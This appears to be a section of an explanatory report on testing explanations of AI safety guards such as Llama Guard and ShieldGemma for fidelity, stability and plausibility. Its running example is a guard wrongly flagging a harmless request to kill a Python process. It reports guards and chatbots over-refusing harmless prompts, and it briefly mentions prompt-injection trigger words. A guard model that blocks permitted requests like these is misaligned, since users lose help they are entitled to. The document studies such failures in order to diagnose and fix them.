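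The sequence does less harm in the mammogram case. Researchers can generate images of the same breast with and without a lesion. A detector that distinguishes them must be using the lesion or its effects on the image, so a map that points elsewhere is probably wrong. A developer has no similar guarantee about what a guard trained on ordinary messages is using.

Their consistency test also needs a stricter condition than stable accuracy, because accuracy can stay the same while decisions change, as when ten predictions become wrong and ten others become right. Stumpf, Teso and Daly (2025), in *Explainability in Focus*, a report on a research seminar, expect similar explanations only when similar inputs produce the same output. They would check fidelity and stability before any study with users, to make sure the explanation is technically sound.

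Stumpf and colleagues also list which criteria matter for which use. An auditor needs to understand the system and needs explanations with high fidelity and stability that cover as many decisions as possible. A developer who wants to improve a model needs explanations she can act on. Plausibility is on neither list, but the verdict should still consider it, because someone has to recognise that patient information is a bad reason for a diagnosis.

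### Three tests on unsafe conversations

Subramanian and colleagues applied versions of all three tests to a safety task. They studied conversations in which a chatbot ends up advancing a harmful aim, although many of the user's turns look innocent. They trained a separate model, MTAG-Probe, to highlight the turns and words that provide the evidence. To label its training data, they replaced a turn or passage with neutral text, let the chatbot answer again and checked whether a judge model scored the new answer as less unsafe. A strength of the study is that these labels reflect what changed the chatbot's behaviour.

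Fidelity was measured by deleting 15% of the user's words and counting how many unsafe results became safe. The word list in the table is a fixed collection of alarming terms and phrases.

| What had to change | Probe's highlights | Random words | Word list |
|---|---|---|---|
| The probe's own verdict | 48.4% | 11.2% | 1.1% |
| Llama Guard's verdict | 50.6% | 17.7% | 7.2% |
| ShieldGemma's verdict | 28.7% | 15.2% | 7.0% |
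| The chatbot's final reply | 84.3% | 49.5% | 33.5% |

The 84.3% figure looks less impressive given that random deletions made almost half of the unsafe replies safe. Still, the probe's highlights did better than random words in every row. The word list did worse than chance, so the models mostly did not depend on the alarming words in these conversations.

The deletion test supports the probe's choice of turns much better than its choice of words. In another control, Subramanian and colleagues kept the turns that the probe had chosen but deleted random passages of the same length within them. This reversed 44.0% of the probe's own verdicts, compared with 48.4% when they deleted the words the probe had highlighted. When they deleted 20% of the words, the difference almost disappeared (49.2% against 49.5%).

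To test stability, Subramanian and colleagues paraphrased the user's turns. The probe's F1 score for finding the right turns fell from 61.9 to 46.9 out of 100. This is indirect evidence, because F1 compares each set of highlights with the labels, not the highlights before paraphrasing with those after. A more direct measure, the rank correlation between the turns' scores before and after paraphrasing, averaged 0.419. The highlighted turns therefore depend a good deal on wording. They do not describe limiting the comparison to conversations whose verdict stayed the same, so some of the changes may be appropriate.

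The small drop in the F1 score for finding the right passages, from 91.4 to 88.0, is not very reassuring. In one of the study's comparisons, 82.4% of the text that counted was evidence, so highlighting all of it would have given an F1 score of about 90.

### What the annotators agreed on

To assess plausibility, two annotators independently read the 182 test conversations labelled unsafe. They recorded the evidence they saw before looking at the probe's highlights, so the highlights could not influence them. They agreed in 90.7% of cases on whether the outcome was unsafe, with a Cohen's κ of 0.782 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), and in 89.6% on whether the conversation contained essential evidence, with a κ of 0.759.

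Both annotators judged the outcome at least partly unsafe in 117 conversations. In 116 of these, the probe highlighted at least one turn from each annotator's list of essential turns. Random turns met this standard in 34.8% of cases and the word list in 18.8%. The standard is lenient because one shared turn with each annotator is enough. On average, about a quarter of the turns that the probe highlighted were on neither annotator's list.

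The selection of conversations matters more, because the plausibility test left out the 48 of 182 conversations in which neither annotator saw an unsafe outcome. If a model wrongly treats such a conversation as unsafe, an accurate highlight of its reasons should look implausible. The test therefore excluded many of the cases most likely to reveal an accurate explanation of a wrong decision.

A different test did include harmless conversations. Subramanian and colleagues collected 587 that contained safety-related language without a harmful aim. The probe highlighted at least one turn in 42.2% of them, slightly more than the word list (37.1%). Two methods that asked a language model for the evidence did far worse, highlighting at least one turn in 81.6% and 93.9%.

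The probe highlighted turns in 248 of these conversations, but its own detector flagged only 120, so at least 128 had highlights with no flag to explain. A developer could hide these by showing highlights only after a flag, but that would not correct the highlights on the harmless conversations that the detector did flag.

### Which model the highlights explain

MTAG-Probe has no access to the workings of Llama Guard or ShieldGemma, and it produces the same highlights whichever guard flagged the conversation. The two guards often disagree. Of 8,057 harmful conversations, Llama Guard flagged 926 and ShieldGemma flagged 1,029, but only 255 were flagged by both, which is 15% of the 1,700 that at least one of them flagged.

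The highlights therefore indicate where a conversation may contain evidence of harm, but they do not establish that a particular guard used that evidence. Deleting the highlighted words reversed about half of Llama Guard's flags and less than a third of ShieldGemma's. In the remaining cases, the guard's decision may have depended on something else, or the remaining words may have contained enough evidence to trigger the flag. An auditor could use the highlights to decide where to start reading, but a developer could not rely on them to reveal a fault specific to Llama Guard.

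The same problem arises when researchers build a second model to imitate the first. In *Dynamic Evaluation for Oversensitivity in LLMs* (2025), Pu, Cheng and colleagues looked for words that cause chatbots to refuse harmless requests such as "How can I kill time on a long flight?" For each of 25 chatbots, they trained a small classifier to predict the chatbot's refusals and computed attribution scores for the words in the classifier's input. They then divided each score by the word's frequency in English. This moves rare words up the ranking regardless of their effect on the chatbot, and probably makes the results look more sensible.

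Pu and colleagues compensated for the differences between the two models by writing new harmless prompts around the top-ranked words and testing them on the chatbots. A refusal confirms that the chatbot wrongly rejects the new prompt. To confirm that the chosen word caused the refusal, one would have to replace the word and test the prompt again.

Islam and Surdeanu's guard highlights words for its own verdicts, so they don't need a second model. They masked the one, two or three words that the guard had most confidently marked as unsafe, and its performance fell further with each additional word. They conclude that the explanations are faithful, but this requires the usual comparison with masking random words. Even in a single guard, one component produces the verdict and another the highlights, so the highlighted words may not be the ones that led to the verdict.

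### An order for the tests

Before testing an explanation, a developer should write down what it claims and how she will use it. A highlight alone doesn't settle what the explanation claims. Shanklin and colleagues look for reasons to prefer a particular claim in three places: the form of the explanation, the rules on what it must disclose, and the purposes of disclosure.

For the question "How do I kill a Python process that hangs?", the claim could be that the guard would have allowed the message if a neutral word had replaced "kill". The developer, who wants to use the explanation to find faults, can test this claim by replacing the word and checking that the flag disappears. She also needs to decide in advance how to combine results from many messages, so that she cannot later choose the method that gives the most favorable result.

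She then tests fidelity. Suppose replacing "kill" with "stop" lowers the score from 0.90 to 0.09, while replacing "hangs" with "freezes" lowers it only to 0.87. This supports the claim for one message, but the message has too few words for a convincing comparison with chance, so she repeats the test on 30 flagged messages. If replacing the highlighted word clears 24 of them and replacing a randomly chosen word clears 3, the explanation method is finding words that the guard relies on.

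*Which Words a Model Fears* (2026) includes a control of this kind. It compares replacing the word most strongly linked to refusal with replacing an inert word. In one set of tests, replacing the linked word lowered refusal by 0.02 to 0.16, while replacing the inert word changed it by 0.01 to 0.04. Because these ranges overlap, each result needs to appear next to its own control.

The stability test comes next. It uses only rewordings that are still flagged and have nearly the same score, with repeated runs on the unchanged message as the baseline. Suppose the explanation still highlights "kill" or "kills" in 18 of 20 such rewordings.

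Testing stability before fidelity, as Lago and colleagues do, can save some effort when a method is obviously noisy. But without fidelity results, a developer may reject an explanation for changing when the basis for the guard's decision also changed. The order of these two tests matters less than not using plausibility to choose which explanations to test.

Last, she asks programmers which words in the original message are evidence of violence. Like the annotators of the unsafe conversations, they should answer before seeing the highlight. If they mark nothing, she can treat their answer as information about the guard, because she already has good evidence that the highlight describes the guard.

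### Patterns of results

The table shows what a developer can conclude from different combinations of the three results. "Low" fidelity means that the highlighted words did no better than random words, and a check for backup words did not explain the failure.

| Fidelity | Stability | Plausibility | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | High | The explanation is sound, and the decision rests on acceptable evidence. |
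| High | High | Low | The explanation is sound. The decision is faulty, or the guard has found a sign that the experts do not know. |
| High | Low | High | The guard uses different but acceptable evidence for different wordings. Each explanation holds only for its own message. |
| High | Low | Low | The guard relies on doubtful evidence that varies with the wording. One explanation will not reveal all of it. |
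| Low | High | High | The explanation is convincing but unsupported. It may reflect a word list or what people expect, and gives no information about the guard's reasons. |
| Low | High | Low | The method probably has a constant fault, such as always choosing the first word. The guard may be fine. |
| Low | Low | High or low | The explanation is unreliable, and its plausibility is irrelevant. |
| High | High | No agreed reference | The explanation is sound, but nobody can yet say whether the decision is. |

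The first row applies only to messages like those tested, because a guard model can flag threats based on relevant features of the text and still flag programming questions based on irrelevant ones.

"High" and "low" also need definitions. Lago and colleagues leave developers to set and justify pass marks for each task. For Llama Guard, a flip rate of 50.6% is high compared with 17.7% for random words, but it leaves about half of the guard's flags unexplained. That rate might be good enough for directing an auditor's attention but too low for telling a user why the guard blocked her.

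### What one score would hide

A single score is easier to report than three, and some researchers have proposed one. Shailya, Rajpal and colleagues (2025), in *LExT*, score language models' written explanations of medical answers by combining plausibility P and fidelity F:

T = 2PF / (P + F)

The combined score is the harmonic mean of plausibility and fidelity, which is low whenever either value is low. A low score can therefore indicate a problem, but it doesn't show which value is low. On questions about pain treatment, Google's Gemma model scored 0.79 for plausibility and 0.23 for fidelity, giving a combined score of 0.36. A model with the two values reversed would get the same score.

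If the highlight on "kill" has a fidelity of 0.9 and a plausibility of 0.1, its combined score is 0.18. A sensible-looking highlight that misrepresents the guard, with a fidelity of 0.1 and a plausibility of 0.9, would get the same score. The score doesn't distinguish these cases, although the developer should repair the guard in the first and withdraw the explanation in the second. An ordinary average doesn't distinguish them either. If both explanations have a stability of 0.9, both average 0.63, which looks like a mediocre pass.

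The components of a score can also hide differences between models. Shailya and colleagues count consistency as half of plausibility, and all six of their models scored above 0.96 on it. They compute consistency as 1 minus the variance of similarity scores. The variance of numbers between 0 and 1 cannot exceed 0.25, so consistency cannot fall below 0.75. Meditron, a medical model that often wrote dialogue instead of answering, scored 0.33 for correctness on the pain questions but 0.66 for plausibility.

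Even an average of several fidelity measures can mislead. *DocXEval* (2026), an evaluation of explanations for models that read documents, found that five faithfulness measures ranked explanation methods similarly, while two others had no correlation with the rest. An average of all seven would depend on how many measures of each kind the evaluation happened to include.

### The verdict on "kill"

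In the running example, the highlight on "kill" has high fidelity, high stability and low plausibility. According to the table, this means either that the decision is faulty or that the model used a sign that experts do not know about. The second is very unlikely here, because programmers know what killing a process means and that it harms nobody. The highlight is therefore a sound explanation of a faulty decision.

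The Python decision is faulty because the guard let "kill" outweigh a context that made the message harmless. The word's high attribution is not itself a fault, since a model can depend heavily on a word and still take its context into account. *Which Words a Model Fears* found that "kill" was the top word for both the safe and the unsafe prompts in XSTest, yet the models' internal refusal signal separated the two groups well, with AUC values between 0.94 and 0.998.

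The developer needs more harmless messages with alarming words to find out how far the problem extends. *Safety Reconstructed* reports such a test, using words typical of prompt injection, an attempt to slip unauthorised instructions to a model. The Granite guard wrongly flagged about 2 of 113 harmless prompts that contained one trigger word and 12 of 113 that contained three. Two other guards flagged none. On XSTest, the guard in *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* wrongly flagged 12 of the 250 safe prompts (4.80%). Guards can evidently avoid most of these mistakes.

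The developer can now tell the programmer that "kill" triggered the flag, that replacing it with "stop" will prevent the flag, and that the flag was a mistake. The auditor can record that the violence policy did not support the block. The developer keeps the explanation method and retrains the guard on pairs such as a threat to kill a person and a request to kill a process.

She then has to repeat the tests on the new guard, because the fidelity result applies only to the old one. If the new guard allows the Python question but still flags "I will kill you tonight", its explanation of the threat may well highlight "kill" again, and this time the word would be a good reason for the flag.
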